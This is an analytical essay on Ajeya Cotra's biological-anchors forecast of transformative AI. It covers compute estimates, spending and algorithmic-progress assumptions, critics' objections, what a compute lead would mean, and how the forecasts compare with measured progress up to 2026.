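Before combining the estimates, Cotra reduced the probability of very low requirements. AlphaStar's training run used about 10²³ FLOP and cost about $1 million. Several companies could have paid much more, and if a slightly larger run could have produced transformative AI, one of them would probably have done it. She therefore ruled out requirements below 10²³ FLOP and reduced the weight on those up to 10²⁷. This removed about 30 percent of the lifetime anchor's probability and raised its median to 10²⁸. It also removed about 10 percent of the short-horizon estimate's probability and hardly changed the others.

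The argument assumes that companies would have recognized the opportunity. It is reasonable evidence that a training run costing a few million dollars would not be enough, since somebody might have tried one on a hunch, but weaker evidence that a run costing a few hundred million would not be.

| Estimate | Median compute with 2020 algorithms | Cotra's weight | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10²⁸ FLOP | 5% | 5% |
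| Short horizon | 10³¹ FLOP | 20% | 25% |
| Genome | 3 × 10³³ FLOP | 10% | 35% |
| Medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP | 30% | 65% |
| Long horizon | 10³⁸ FLOP | 15% | 80% |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ FLOP | 10% | 90% |
| None of these is enough | more than evolution | 10% | 100% |

Each weight is her probability that the smallest sufficient amount of compute is close to the corresponding estimate. The weights are judgments, and she expected other people to choose different ones. She regarded the long-horizon estimate as a cautious default because it assumes a model somewhat larger than the brain, feedback as slow as evolution's, and no shortcuts. She thought there was an 80 percent chance that this much compute or less would be enough. She gave the medium horizon the largest weight because she expected shortcuts to shorten the horizon from months to hours or days, but not to seconds.

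Cotra gave a 10 percent chance that even the total compute used by evolution would be too little to train advanced AI. AlphaStar learned to play StarCraft well using less compute than all animals together perform in a second. This showed that training could produce some abilities with far less compute than evolution had used.

*A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* points out that the combined estimate spans more than 20 orders of magnitude. The anchors therefore provide little information about the exact amount of compute that AI needs. They still assign most of the probability to amounts far larger than any developer could buy in 2020, but that developers could buy later in the century.

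### When somebody could afford it

To turn FLOP estimates into dates, Cotra forecast three trends: the price of compute, the efficiency of algorithms, and how much somebody would spend on a single training run. She expected the price of compute to halve every 2.5 years until it approached a limit. She called this the least reliable forecast in her report, especially after 2040.

She based her estimate of algorithmic progress mainly on a study of image-recognition programs, in which the compute needed for a fixed level of accuracy halved every 16 months from 2012 to 2019. She expected slower progress toward transformative AI, because nobody could measure that goal and optimize for it directly. In her model, the compute requirement halves every 2 to 3.5 years, depending on the anchor, and the total reduction is limited to between a hundredfold and a hundred-thousandfold. She had spent less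 time on this input than on any other, according to a passage from her report reproduced by Astral Codex Ten, and it later turned out to be her most consequential mistake.

The spending forecast in Cotra's report starts with a $1 billion training run in 2025. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* quotes Cotra's reasoning about what a company would pay for a model that could transform the economy. Microsoft and Google's parent each had over $100 billion in cash, and a company might borrow another 10 to 50 percent of its market value for such a project. Cotra concluded that by 2040 a company could spend hundreds of billions of dollars on it, including about $100 billion on the final training run. That implies spending doubles roughly every two years, though her model uses a doubling time of 2.5 years.

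Spending can't keep outgrowing the economy, so Cotra capped it at 1 percent of the largest country's annual output, which she expected to grow 3 percent a year. She based the cap on two American megaprojects. The Manhattan Project cost a total of about 1.7 percent of one year's output over five years, and the Apollo program cost about 3.6 percent over its four peak years.

A simplified calculation combining the trends starts from Cotra's 2020 price of one dollar for 10¹⁷ FLOP. It uses the medium-horizon estimate, in which the compute requirement halves every two years until it has fallen a thousandfold.

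| Year | Largest budget for one run | Compute it buys | Compute required |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $1 billion | 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 5 × 10³³ FLOP |
| 2035 | $16 billion | 10²⁹ FLOP | 2 × 10³² FLOP |
| 2045 | $260 billion | 3 × 10³¹ FLOP | 3 × 10³¹ FLOP |

In 2025 the budget buys less than a millionth of the required compute, but the gap closes in 20 years if trends hold steady. Cotra's full model includes all the anchors and assumes that progress slows gradually as it nears its limits. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* reports that the model gives a 10 percent chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50 percent by 2052 and almost 80 percent by 2100. The model also allows a 10 percent chance that every anchor is too low, and treats that case as no transformative AI this century.

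These dates are for when somebody could afford the training run. A developer would also need suitable data and might run into technical problems or regulation, but someone might find a cheaper route to transformative AI first. Cotra judged that these considerations roughly cancelled out and rounded her median to 2050.

The model's result is sensitive to its inputs. Cotra's best guess was an 18 percent chance of transformative AI by 2036, but *Red teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* notes that her conservative inputs gave 2 percent and her aggressive ones 45 percent. In a 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked superforecasters, people with strong forecasting records, about some of the trends the model uses. Their answers implied that spending on the largest run would double only every 8.4 years and that compute prices would halve every 4.1 years. Hadshar found that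 Cotra's model gives a median of about 2090 with those inputs, and that slower growth in spending accounted for more of the difference than any other input. In this model, the arrival date of transformative AI therefore depends heavily on the size of the biggest budget.

### What a threshold would mean for a lead

Cotra's model estimates when somebody could afford the training run, not how far ahead of others they would be. Any conclusion about a lead is an inference from her model, not her own claim. If advanced AI requires a certain amount of compute, the developer that can put the most into a single run reaches that amount first. Others reach it later, as their budgets grow and the requirement falls.

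The earlier formula gives the delay as t = ln R / ln g, where R is the ratio between the two developers' budgets for one run, and g combines the yearly growth in the compute they can afford with the yearly fall in the requirement. In Cotra's model, spending and the compute each dollar buys both double every 2.5 years, so the compute a developer can afford grows about 1.74-fold a year. A requirement that halves every two years multiplies this by about 1.41, making g about 2.46. A tenfold budget then gives a lead of 2.6 years, compared with about one year at the faster rates of recent years.

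| Follower with a tenth of the leader's budget | Requirement halves every 2 years | Requirement has stopped falling |
|---|---|---|
| Budget keeps growing at the model's rate | 2.6 years | 4.2 years |
| Budget stays fixed | 3.7 years | 8.3 years |

If the leader also has secret methods that are three times as efficient, its lead over a follower whose budget keeps growing would rise from 2.6 to 3.8 years.

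A lead of this length would matter more if transformative AI arrives at a threshold than if AI improves smoothly, because only the leader would have transformative AI during that time. At 30 percent a year, the growth rate Cotra associates with such AI, an economy almost doubles in 2.6 years. The leader could also use the model to improve its own research, an effect the formula leaves out.

How many developers can compete depends on how much compute advanced AI requires. On Cotra's assumptions, the median requirement for the lifetime anchor would become affordable around 2028, at about $2 billion. Many companies and governments could pay that, so the winner might have several rivals close behind. For the medium horizon, a single run in 2045 would cost about $260 billion, more than Amazon, the biggest spender on data centers, plans to invest in 2026. Very few organizations could pay that much.

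Reaching a compute threshold depends on the size of a single training run, which favors governments that can pool resources for one project. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get?* calculates that a US project spending the same share of the economy as the Apollo program at its peak, about $244 billion a year for three years, could carry out a training run of about 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. That would be roughly two years ahead of the existing trend, so if everyone else stayed on trend, the project would gain only a limited head start.

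All this assumes a fairly sharp threshold. Cotra expected progress to be broadly continuous, and she objected to the lifetime anchor partly because it would require the world to jump to rapid growth without intermediate stages. If capability rises gradually near the required amount of compute, a follower with a third of the leader's compute may already have a model that does much of the same work. The leader would still reach each stage first, but its advantage would be closer to the ordinary lag between developers than to sole possession of a transformative technology.

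## Objections to treating brain-scale compute as a threshold

A compute threshold helps the biggest spender only if it exists, and planners can use it only if they know roughly where it is. Critics doubt that planners can locate it by studying the brain. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky (2021) rejects Cotra's whole approach, while others object to particular steps in her calculation.

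### Brains and chips use computation differently

In an essay written as a dialogue with imagined versions of Moravec and Open Philanthropy, Yudkowsky argues against using estimates of the brain's computation to predict when AI will arrive. His main example is electricity. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that AI will arrive once computers can draw 20 watts, because we know that brains and chips use energy in very different ways. We know much less about how brains use computation, and nothing about how the first very capable AI will use it. Yudkowsky thinks this ignorance makes comparing the two by computation look better than it is, and that combining two unknowns doesn't produce a prediction.

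Yudkowsky expects a good enough engineer to need less computation than the brain does. Neurons can usually fire at most about 200 times a second, so the brain has to do many things at once. A chip can do billions of steps a second in sequence, and some problems take far less computation to solve that way. Synapses are also noisy, so exact arithmetic takes a brain a lot of work. And by Yudkowsky's estimate, the brain's computation uses about half a million times the minimum energy that physics allows.

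In his view, the date of advanced AI depends on how much compute is available, how much researchers know, and how much compute they need at each level of knowledge. Forecasters can plot only the first of these on a graph. The requirement falls as knowledge grows, and at some point the available compute will exceed it. The brain is evidence only of how much compute evolution's methods required, so forecasters can't use it to predict when that will happen.

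Karnofsky replies, in a passage quoted by Astral Codex Ten, that compute is a much better measure than electricity. He would take a forecast based on watts seriously if AI got steadily better as it used more power, if machines that ran on an insect's power had roughly an insect's abilities, and if there were no better measure. He thinks compute comes close to meeting the same conditions. Scaling laws support the claim that AI improves steadily with compute, but the match between insects and machines with similar compute is much looser. His argument is a good reason to measure AI progress in compute, but a weaker reason to expect machines to need about as much compute as the brain.

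### New methods and old forecasts

Cotra's model accounts for improvements in algorithms, but Yudkowsky doubted that a smooth trend could represent a change of method. If the compute needed for a task halves every two or three years, he argued, methods from before 2017 should have matched GPT-2, a 2019 language model, with only about twice its compute. Methods from 2006 should have played Go at a professional level with 8 to 16 times the compute of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. He found both implausible, since researchers in 2006 were only beginning to train networks with more than a few layers.

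Later measurements support him on language models, since Gundlach's team found that the Transformer's advantage over the older LSTM design grew with scale.

Several researchers defended Cotra in an exchange that Astral Codex Ten reproduces. Carl Shulman argued that compute had grown by many orders of magnitude while human research effort had grown by only a few, so compute probably explained more of the progress. Researchers often find a new method once they have enough compute to make it work. Mark Xu added that each method improves with compute up to a point and then levels off, and that new methods extend the range over which more compute helps.

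Chess offers a rough way to compare the contributions of hardware and software. Christiano compared Fritz, which won the 1995 world computer chess championship, with a modern program. Modern software would have let a team win that championship with about a fiftieth of the compute, while modern hardware would have made the compute far more than a thousand times cheaper. Hardware mattered more by this measure, but software mattered more for reaching the 2015 level of play, which the old software could not have done on any realistic computer.

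People still disagree about whether a change of the kind Yudkowsky expected has happened. Scott Alexander, writing in Astral Codex Ten in February 2026, thinks it has not, and treats the arrival of reasoning models in 2024 as a kink in the trend. Other critics count it as such a change, because reasoning models improved much more than their extra training compute would suggest. The disagreement is partly about what to call a new method, but a forecast based only on training compute misses the gains from using more compute to answer each question.

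### An efficiency discount without a date

Cotra gave her model ten times the brain's computation to allow for engineers' inefficiency. In a comment that Alexander reproduced in *Open Thread 422* in 2026, David Schneider-Joseph questioned the comparisons behind this kind of discount. They included dialysis machines and kidneys, solar panels and leaves, and the energy efficiency of an Nvidia chip. Most had little to do with the state of machine learning in 2020, and they would have led to a very similar result twenty years earlier or later.

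This matters because Cotra's figures are supposed to describe what training would take with 2020 algorithms, and her model then lowers them to account for later progress. If somebody had made the same comparisons in 2000 and assumed that the requirement halves every two years, their forecast for 2020 would have been about a thousandth of the original figure. Somebody who made the comparisons in 2020 would use the original figure for that same year. Comparisons involving kidneys and solar panels can't show which forecast is right.

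The date when someone can first afford the training run depends heavily on how much compute it requires. In the earlier simplified calculation for the medium horizon, that date was 2045, at about $260 billion. If the true compute requirement in 2020 was a thousand times lower, the run becomes affordable around 2035, at about $18 billion. If it was a thousand times higher, nobody can afford the run until the 2060s, even if chips keep getting cheaper at the same pace.

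A smaller mistake in the discount would also shift the date noticeably. Under Cotra's formula, a tenfold change in the model's size changes its training compute about 63-fold. Removing her tenfold discount would bring the date forward by six or seven years.

The best reply is that other parts of her estimate did depend on the machine learning of 2020. She based the amount of training data a model needs partly on existing models, and she compared AI systems with animals that have similar computing power. By her estimate, DeepMind's AlphaStar used about as much computation as a honeybee's brain and seemed about equally impressive. Alexander questioned this comparison in Astral Codex Ten because AlphaStar's skill was playing StarCraft, which bees don't do.

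He also noticed in 2022 that the comparison with solar power was unstable, because solar technology had improved by orders of magnitude in a few decades. The discount could therefore change over twenty years because of progress in solar panels rather than in AI. Schneider-Joseph's objection seems right about the discount, but it doesn't apply to the whole formula. Alexander found the objection interesting enough to publish and asked whether everyone who had studied the report had missed it.

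### Counting nematodes

Nematodes did most of the computation counted in the evolution anchor, and critics object that this has no obvious bearing on how humans became intelligent. A larger nematode population would raise the estimate without making intelligence any harder to produce.

In *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, Ahuja and Schmidt (2023) collected criticisms of Cotra's evolution anchor and worked out how much each would change it. Some critics think Cotra counted too little compute, because a computer would also have to simulate the environment in which animals evolved. Another concern is that we could only observe a history in which evolution produced intelligent life. If such life is rare, evolution may usually need many more attempts than our own history suggests.

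| How to estimate the compute | Result |
|---|---|
| Cotra's count of all nervous systems | 10⁴¹ FLOP |
| Cotra's count plus a simple simulated environment | still about 10⁴¹ FLOP |
| Solar energy, converted at the physical minimum per operation | 10⁴⁵ FLOP |
| Solar energy, converted at the human brain's efficiency | 6 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP |
| Solar energy, converted at the human body's efficiency | 2 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP |
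| Cotra's count, allowing for how rare intelligence may be | up to 10⁴⁷ FLOP |
| A simulation of every molecule on Earth | 10⁶⁰ FLOP |

The estimates differ by almost 20 orders of magnitude, partly because some measure the compute evolution used and others measure the compute people would need to repeat it on a computer. Ahuja and Schmidt prefer the estimates based on the efficiency of real bodies, which happen to be close to Cotra's figure.

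Cotra's defenders reply that the evolution anchor is only a rough upper limit and that removing it hardly changes the forecast. Without it, her remaining weights add up to 90 percent. The lifetime, short-horizon and genome estimates make up 39 percent of that total, and adding the medium horizon brings the share to 72 percent, so the midpoint is still within the medium-horizon estimate. It stays there if the lifetime anchor is removed too. Alexander likewise says in Astral Codex Ten that the highest and lowest anchors cancel out.

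Critics find this cancellation worrying because they see little reason to trust a method's more sensible-looking estimates when it also produces one that nobody would defend in detail. This is a fair complaint about Cotra's choice of anchors, but it doesn't identify an error in the medium-horizon estimate, on which the median mostly depends.

Yudkowsky thought all such anchors were bad, but he suggested another way to use the evolution figure. Rerunning evolution takes roughly the compute needed to create intelligence with no idea how minds work, while running a single brain takes closer to the amount needed by somebody who knows exactly what to build. The requirement should therefore fall from the first figure toward the second as researchers learn more. He thought that gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a network's parameters step by step, had already lowered it by ten orders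 of magnitude. If he is right, the evolution anchor overstates the compute researchers now need.

### How much depends on cheaper chips

The blogger Nostalgebraist argued that Cotra's elaborate model mostly restates one assumption, that computing power will keep getting cheaper. If it gets cheap enough, somebody can afford even to rerun evolution. Nostalgebraist varied this assumption and left the rest of the model unchanged.

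| Total improvement in compute per dollar | Chance of transformative AI by 2100 |
|---|---|
| None | 34% |
| About 860-fold | 52% |
| About 86,000-fold | 66% |
| About 8.6 million-fold, Cotra's forecast | 78% |

Cheaper chips account for more than half of the final probability, but the other 34 points come from better algorithms and bigger budgets. Each tenfold improvement adds about six or seven points. We should expect this steady rise from a model that spreads its probability over some 20 orders of magnitude, so it isn't a sign of a mistake.

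Some anchors depend much more on chips getting cheaper. In the simplified medium-horizon calculation, the compute requirement eventually falls to about 3 × 10³¹ FLOP. That much compute would cost $300 trillion at 2020 prices, far more than the world produces in a year, so nobody would reach it this century without cheaper chips.

Alexander replies in Astral Codex Ten that every forecast has background assumptions, and that Cotra's model is still useful because it calculates a date from them. He agrees with Nostalgebraist's more general point that a complicated model can depend on one or two rough guesses. The guess that caused the most trouble turned out to be the one about algorithmic progress, which Nostalgebraist mentioned only briefly.

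Rapid growth in effective compute also makes very different anchors produce similar dates. At the growth rates in the simplified calculation, the effective compute a developer can afford increases a millionfold in about 15 years. Astral Codex Ten notes that four of Cotra's six anchors give dates within twenty years of 2050. This agreement therefore isn't strong evidence that the anchors are right.

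Yudkowsky was suspicious of Cotra's median forecast, which was 32 years away, because it fit Platt's law, a half-serious rule that forecasters always place strong AI thirty years away. The historical record fits the rule only loosely. When Matthew Barnett fitted a line to past forecasts, the line matched them poorly until he left out dates after 2100, and the median forecast was then 25 years away. Even a perfect match with the rule would be a reason for suspicion but would not show where Cotra had gone wrong.

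### Combining learning and design

Cotra divided her probability among estimates that contradict each other. The economist David Roodman, who reviewed a draft of her report in April 2020, objected that this wastes information. He argued that if all the estimates are of the same quantity, we should multiply their probability distributions, which favors values that fit all of them reasonably well.

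If the lifetime and evolution anchors are represented by bell curves of equal width on a logarithmic scale, centered on 10²⁸ and 10⁴¹ FLOP respectively, averaging the curves leaves two separate humps. Multiplying them gives a single hump halfway between, at about 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP, a value that may be very unlikely under both curves. By coincidence, this is also Cotra's medium-horizon median.

The usual reply is that Cotra's anchors are rival hypotheses, not repeated measurements. The first transformative system might need about as much compute as a human lifetime or about as much as evolution, but not both. If so, a weighted average is the right way to combine them. The mathematics is correct, but the reply doesn't address Roodman's main proposal.

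He wanted one model with two levels of search. At the lower level, training adjusts a network's parameters, much as an animal learns during its life. At the upper level, researchers try different designs and training methods, much as evolution tries different brains. Each complete training run is one step in the upper search. In its simplest form,

total compute = number of designs tried × compute per training run

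The lifetime and evolution anchors can then be treated as parts of the same calculation, which multiplies the compute for one lifetime by the number of lifetimes needed. Evolution's 10⁴¹ FLOP equals 10¹⁷ human lifetimes of 10²⁴ FLOP each. Researchers choose their experiments deliberately, so they should need far fewer attempts than evolution did. If a thousand full-size attempts were enough, the total would be 10²⁷ FLOP. The main weakness of this proposal is that nobody knows how many attempts would be needed.

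Developers' budgets look like Roodman's two levels, in that final training runs take only a small share of research and development compute. Cotra's model instead estimates when somebody could afford a single successful run.

### A bound instead of a date

Karnofsky, in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, accepts most of the criticisms he has heard but still defends the method. He thinks it unlikely that anyone will build transformative AI through one enormous run of trial and error. He expects useful narrow systems to attract money, data and attention that help developers build broader systems, until some combination of these systems can automate much of science. He also grants that setting up suitable training tasks may be harder than buying the compute.

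Cotra's model leaves out factors that will almost certainly matter, whereas climate scientists try to include every major influence on temperature in their models. Karnofsky therefore doesn't treat the model's median as the most likely date. He uses the model, together with informal judgment, to decide which probabilities are reasonable.

| Transformative AI by | Karnofsky's probability | Range he could sympathize with |
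|---|---|---|
| 2036 | at least 10% | 10% to 50% |
| 2060 | 50% | 25% to 75% |
| 2100 | about 67% | 33% to 90% |

He reasons that in 2060 developers will be able to afford training runs about as large as anyone could imagine needing, with models ten times the size of the brain, and will have had forty years to solve other problems. Cotra projects that by 2100 they could perform as many computations as all animals in history have. He would be surprised if that much compute and time were not enough.

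Yudkowsky anticipated this defense. He argued that affordable compute sets a latest date for advanced AI only if known methods would work at that scale, and he doubted they would. He guessed that scaling up GPT-3's exact design would level off at about GPT-4's ability. Today's models are far better than GPT-4, but partly because developers trained them to reason, which his guess did not cover.

He also conceded that if Cotra's estimate was predictably too high, it should at least have worked as a rough upper limit, which was in tension with his own argument. He concluded that the estimate provides very little information, and he expected AI sooner for separate reasons.

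Critics returned to the argument in 2026, pointing out that a rough calculation with many inputs can work well when each input is nearly right. If five inputs are each off by a factor of two in random directions, the result is typically off by a factor of about five. But Cotra's horizon alone ranges from one second to 32 years, a factor of a billion. Using several anchors doesn't help if none of them has much to do with how people will build AI. These critics also think that a forecast should be judged by its accuracy, however careful its caveats, and that Yudkowsky's expectation of earlier AI was more accurate.

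Their argument is stronger against Karnofsky's limit on the odds for 2036 than against his view that transformative AI will probably arrive by 2060, which is compatible with fast progress. He had little sympathy for anyone who put the chance by 2036 above 50 percent, and that limit now looks much too strict. In early 2026, Astral Codex Ten described most forecasts as falling between the late 2020s and the 2040s. An estimate of how much compute would surely be enough doesn't rule out success with much less.

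### What happened when computers reached brain scale

Computers have already passed several of the figures that researchers derived from the brain.

| Figure | When computers passed it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ operations a second, Moravec's 1988 estimate for the brain | 2008, with a supercomputer | No strong AI, which he expected around 2010 |
| 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, near the top of Carlsmith's range | By 2022, with a supercomputer in Japan | No human-level AI |
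| 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, Carlsmith's central estimate | Early 2020s, with a single H100 | Faster training and cheaper use, but no sudden jump |
| 10²⁴ FLOP, the computation in a human lifetime | Between GPT-3 in 2020 and GPT-4 in 2023 | Much better language models, but not transformative AI |

Alexander joked in 2022 that if a human brain's lifetime computation were enough for human-level AI, OpenAI should have reached it by accident while making a prototype of GPT-4. The largest training runs have since probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP, or a hundred lifetimes. Progress over this period was fast, with no special change at 10²⁴ FLOP, or one lifetime. According to Astral Codex Ten, models went from completing tasks that take people seconds to completing tasks that take hours, and by early 2026 they were approaching tasks that take a full day.

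These results are strong evidence against Moravec's expectation that human-level AI would come soon after computers matched the brain's speed. They are much weaker evidence against Cotra, who gave even the lifetime anchor a median of 10²⁸ FLOP and put most of her probability far above that. They also can't show that a computer has matched the brain, because Carlsmith's range is so wide that the brain may be anywhere from a hundred times slower than an H100 to a hundred times faster.

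Even if a chip is as fast as a brain, somebody must first create a brain-sized program to run on it. A less important obstacle is that the chip needs enough memory to hold the program. Cotra's hypothetical model has 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, which at one byte each would fill the memory of about 3,750 H100s with 80 gigabytes apiece.

Training compute measures the total calculation used to create a model, not how fast the model runs. A cluster of 100,000 H100s, running at 30 percent of peak speed, does a human lifetime's 10²⁴ FLOP in about nine hours. But developers can divide that total between model size and data in very different ways. They could train a model with 70 billion parameters on 2.4 trillion tokens, or one as large as Cotra's on only about 560 million. Neither training run would resemble a childhood. The smaller model would read far more than any person could, and the larger one would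 read about as much as a person could in a few years.

What a model learns depends on its data, its tasks and the feedback it gets. AlphaStar's training took about a tenth of a human lifetime's computation and produced an excellent StarCraft player that could do nothing else. With the same compute, a developer could have trained a language model that wrote passable essays but couldn't play StarCraft well. Scaling laws can't show which abilities a model needs to transform an economy, or how much compute those abilities take.

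### What the objections mean for a compute lead

A new method of the kind Yudkowsky expects could let a follower overtake the biggest spender, but only if the follower finds it first and keeps it secret. A follower with a tenth of the leader's compute would need methods ten times as efficient. If algorithms improve threefold a year, its methods would have to be about two years ahead of the leader's. Algorithms improved more slowly in chess, where a fiftyfold gain took about twenty years.

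Schneider-Joseph's objection affects how many developers could reach a threshold. Almost no one could afford a $260 billion training run, but an $18 billion run would cost any of the four biggest cloud companies less than two months of its planned capital spending for 2026, so the first to succeed would probably have several close rivals. Dropping the evolution anchor also suggests more rivals, though more weakly, because it removes a case in which only the very richest developers could ever pay.

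If Nostalgebraist is right that the forecast depends on cheaper chips, a follower's chance of catching up depends on them too. Under Cotra's assumptions, an actor with ten times a follower's budget leads by 2.6 years if the follower's budget keeps growing. If chip prices stopped falling but algorithms kept improving, the lead would be 3.7 years. A follower with a fixed budget would then need 6.6 years to reach the leader's starting level, compared with 3.7 years if prices kept falling.

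If Karnofsky is right that many AI systems will transform the economy together, no single training run will decide the outcome, and rivals will trail the leader by only the usual lag.

In Roodman's two-level model, the value of a compute lead depends heavily on secrecy. Suppose finding the right design takes nine-tenths of the compute and the final training run takes the rest. If a leader has ten times a follower's chips, only the leader has enough compute for the search. But if the design leaks, the follower needs only the remaining tenth, which its own chips can supply.

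## How the brain-based forecasts have fared since 2020

By February 2026, few forecasters still expected transformative AI to take until the 2050s, and Alexander concluded in Astral Codex Ten that Cotra's headline date "no longer seems plausible". He thinks most of her model held up, because progress did come from more compute and was smooth enough to measure. In his view, the main mistake was her estimate of how fast better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given ability. That speed also affects how long a compute lead can keep the richest developer ahead, which could be years if the requirement falls slowly but much less if it falls quickly.

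### Earlier dates from Cotra and Davidson

In 2022, Cotra moved her median forecast for transformative AI from about 2050 to about 2040 and roughly doubled her probability of it arriving by 2036, to 35 percent. She had originally pictured a model that could do almost any remote job, especially scientific research. Her main reason for the change was that she now thought automating most of AI research would be enough, because the resulting systems could soon automate the rest. Such a model could be smaller and might need less training on long tasks.

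She also corrected her estimate of the price of compute in 2020, when a dollar bought nearly ten times as much as she had assumed. At her model's growth rates, this correction alone brings the date forward by about two and a half years. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten points out that none of her changes simply assumed faster algorithmic progress, and that she attributed most of them to further thought and discussion rather than to events.

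Tom Davidson's 2023 model added the effect of AI speeding up AI research. It tracks the share of tasks, weighted by economic value, that AI could do. As that share grows, AI attracts more investment and does more of the research on chips and algorithms, so the next models arrive sooner. Davidson's central guess was that going from 1 to 20 percent of tasks would take a hundred times more effective compute, and going from 20 to 100 percent would take another ten thousand times more. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* reports that he expected the second stage to last about three years, and that adding the feedback from AI to AI research moved the median forecast from 2053 to 2043.

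Cotra's own expectations have kept changing. Epoch AI guesses that her latest median is in the 2030s. In January 2026, on the blog Planned Obsolescence, she gave a 10 percent chance that AI would do nearly all AI research at the leading company by the end of the year. She meant that the company could fire its whole technical staff and lose less than a quarter of its speed. She thought this was much more likely to happen within three to five years.

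FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) names five other forecasters who moved their dates later during 2025 and only one who moved earlier, but everyone who revised a date between January and April 2026 moved it earlier. Because these dates shift as new models come out, comparing the forecasts' inputs with data is a better test.

### The inputs compared with the data

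John Crox made that comparison in 2025, using Epoch AI's measurements, and Alexander relies on it. He credits Cotra and Davidson with coming close on spending and chip prices. But they left out the growing length of training runs and assumed that algorithms would improve by about 30 percent a year, when the measured rate was about 200 percent.

| Yearly growth | Assumed | Measured |
|---|---|---|
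| Physical compute in the largest run | about 1.9-fold | 3.6-fold |
| Algorithmic efficiency | about 1.3-fold | 3.0-fold |
| Effective compute | about 2.5-fold | 10.7-fold |

Alexander gives the assumed growth in effective compute as 3.6-fold, which looks like a mistake, because 3.6 is the measured growth in physical compute. The table instead uses 2.5, from *Takeoff speeds update*, which appears to be Crox's full analysis. With that figure, algorithms account for a little under three-fifths of the shortfall on a logarithmic scale. Physical compute accounts for the rest, so the forecasts also underestimated how fast the biggest training runs would grow.

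Alexander reports that Davidson's model gives 2030 once Epoch AI's numbers replace the old ones, but the new growth rates alone move the model only from 2040, its central date in *Takeoff speeds update*, to late 2034. The 2030 date also depends on a much lower compute requirement. *Takeoff speeds update* starts from a guess that the best AI of late 2024 could do about 2.5 percent of AI research tasks and an estimate that the effective compute behind those systems was 10²⁷ FLOP. Applying Davidson's steps from there puts full automation at 2 × 10³² FLOP, compared with the 10³⁶ he had assumed.

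The 2.5 percent figure is the weakest part of this estimate. With 10 percent and faster growth, the update's estimate was full automation by the end of 2026, which has not happened. With 1 percent and a serious slowdown, the date was around 2035. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* argues that estimating the requirement was always the hard part, and that Cotra got it seriously wrong.

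### How far the requirement can fall

Cotra assumed a limit on how much algorithms could reduce the requirement, which was a thousandfold in the medium-horizon case. The 2045 result from the simplified medium-horizon calculation depends heavily on this limit.

| Algorithmic progress | Limit on the total reduction | Growth in affordable compute | Year the run becomes affordable |
|---|---|---|---|
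| Halving every 2 years | 1,000-fold | 1.74-fold a year | 2045 |
| 3-fold a year | 1,000-fold | 1.74-fold a year | 2045 |
| 3-fold a year | none | 1.74-fold a year | 2033 |
| 3-fold a year | 1,000-fold | 3.6-fold a year | 2034 |
| 3-fold a year | none | 3.6-fold a year | 2030 |

In this example, correcting only the rate of algorithmic progress leaves the forecast at 2045. The requirement falls to its floor of 3 × 10³¹ FLOP in 2026 instead of 2040, but the budget still doesn't reach that level until 2045. Alexander's claim that this one correction would have brought the forecast very close to today's dates therefore holds here only if the floor is also removed.

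There is good reason to drop the compute floor. If algorithms have improved threefold a year since 2020, they passed a thousandfold improvement in 2026, and if they have improved sixfold a year, they passed it before the end of 2023. Even if the floor were real, developers might struggle to reach it. *Takeoff speeds update* forecasts that power will constrain training runs at around 10²⁹ FLOP, chip production and data at around 10³⁰, and communication within data centers at around 10³¹.

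### Why a study of image classifiers misled

In the image-recognition study behind Cotra's estimate, Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown retrained six models, stopping each one when it matched the accuracy of AlexNet, the best model of 2012. They found that the compute needed to reach that accuracy fell by a factor of 1.7 a year. Cotra assumed slower progress for transformative AI, partly because it might require separate advances in vision, language and movement.

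The study measured progress toward a goal researchers had already reached in 2012. Alexander cites later research in which the apparent speed of progress varied tenfold between easy and hard tasks. On an easy task, researchers have already found most of the ways to save compute.

The scale of training runs may be another reason. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* estimates a 20-fold algorithmic gain for small runs, less than the 32-fold gain it allows for better hardware. Spread over a decade, the 20-fold gain is about 35 percent a year, close to Cotra's assumption. Her figure may have been roughly right for small models but badly wrong for the large ones she was forecasting.

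A commenter on Astral Codex Ten suspects that social pressure shaped Cotra's forecast, and that with a better estimate of algorithmic progress she would have adjusted other inputs until the date looked reasonable again. Alexander replied that she had little choice of estimate because only one real study of algorithmic progress was available. He added that her forecast would still have been far too late even if she had rounded the study's result up instead of down.

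A wider range would have improved the model's forecast more than a better single estimate. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behavior, criticized the model for treating core inputs as fixed values. The model gave less than a 10 percent chance to dates as early as the median forecast of early 2026.

### Measurements of algorithmic progress

Later studies have found that algorithms improve much faster than Cotra assumed, but their estimates vary. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a range of twofold to sixfold a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates of roughly threefold to fourfold, including one from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

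*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts many tests on a common scale so researchers can compare models that were never run on the same test. It estimates that capability rises by 0.297 units a year at constant training compute, and by 0.168 units for each 2.7-fold increase in compute. A year of algorithmic progress therefore raises capability as much as multiplying compute by exp(0.297 / 0.168), or about six. Among the models with the best algorithms, the estimated multiple is nine.

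The highest estimate comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. For each capability level, it tracks the models that set new records for reaching that level with the least compute. Critics say that a few large, inefficient models, such as xAI's Grok, inflate the result by making the compute needed at the start look higher. According to a reply in the discussion of the paper, levels without those models still show 16- to 26-fold progress a year.

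| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute for a fixed capability | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's 2024 study | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, main estimate | 6-fold | 1 to 50 |
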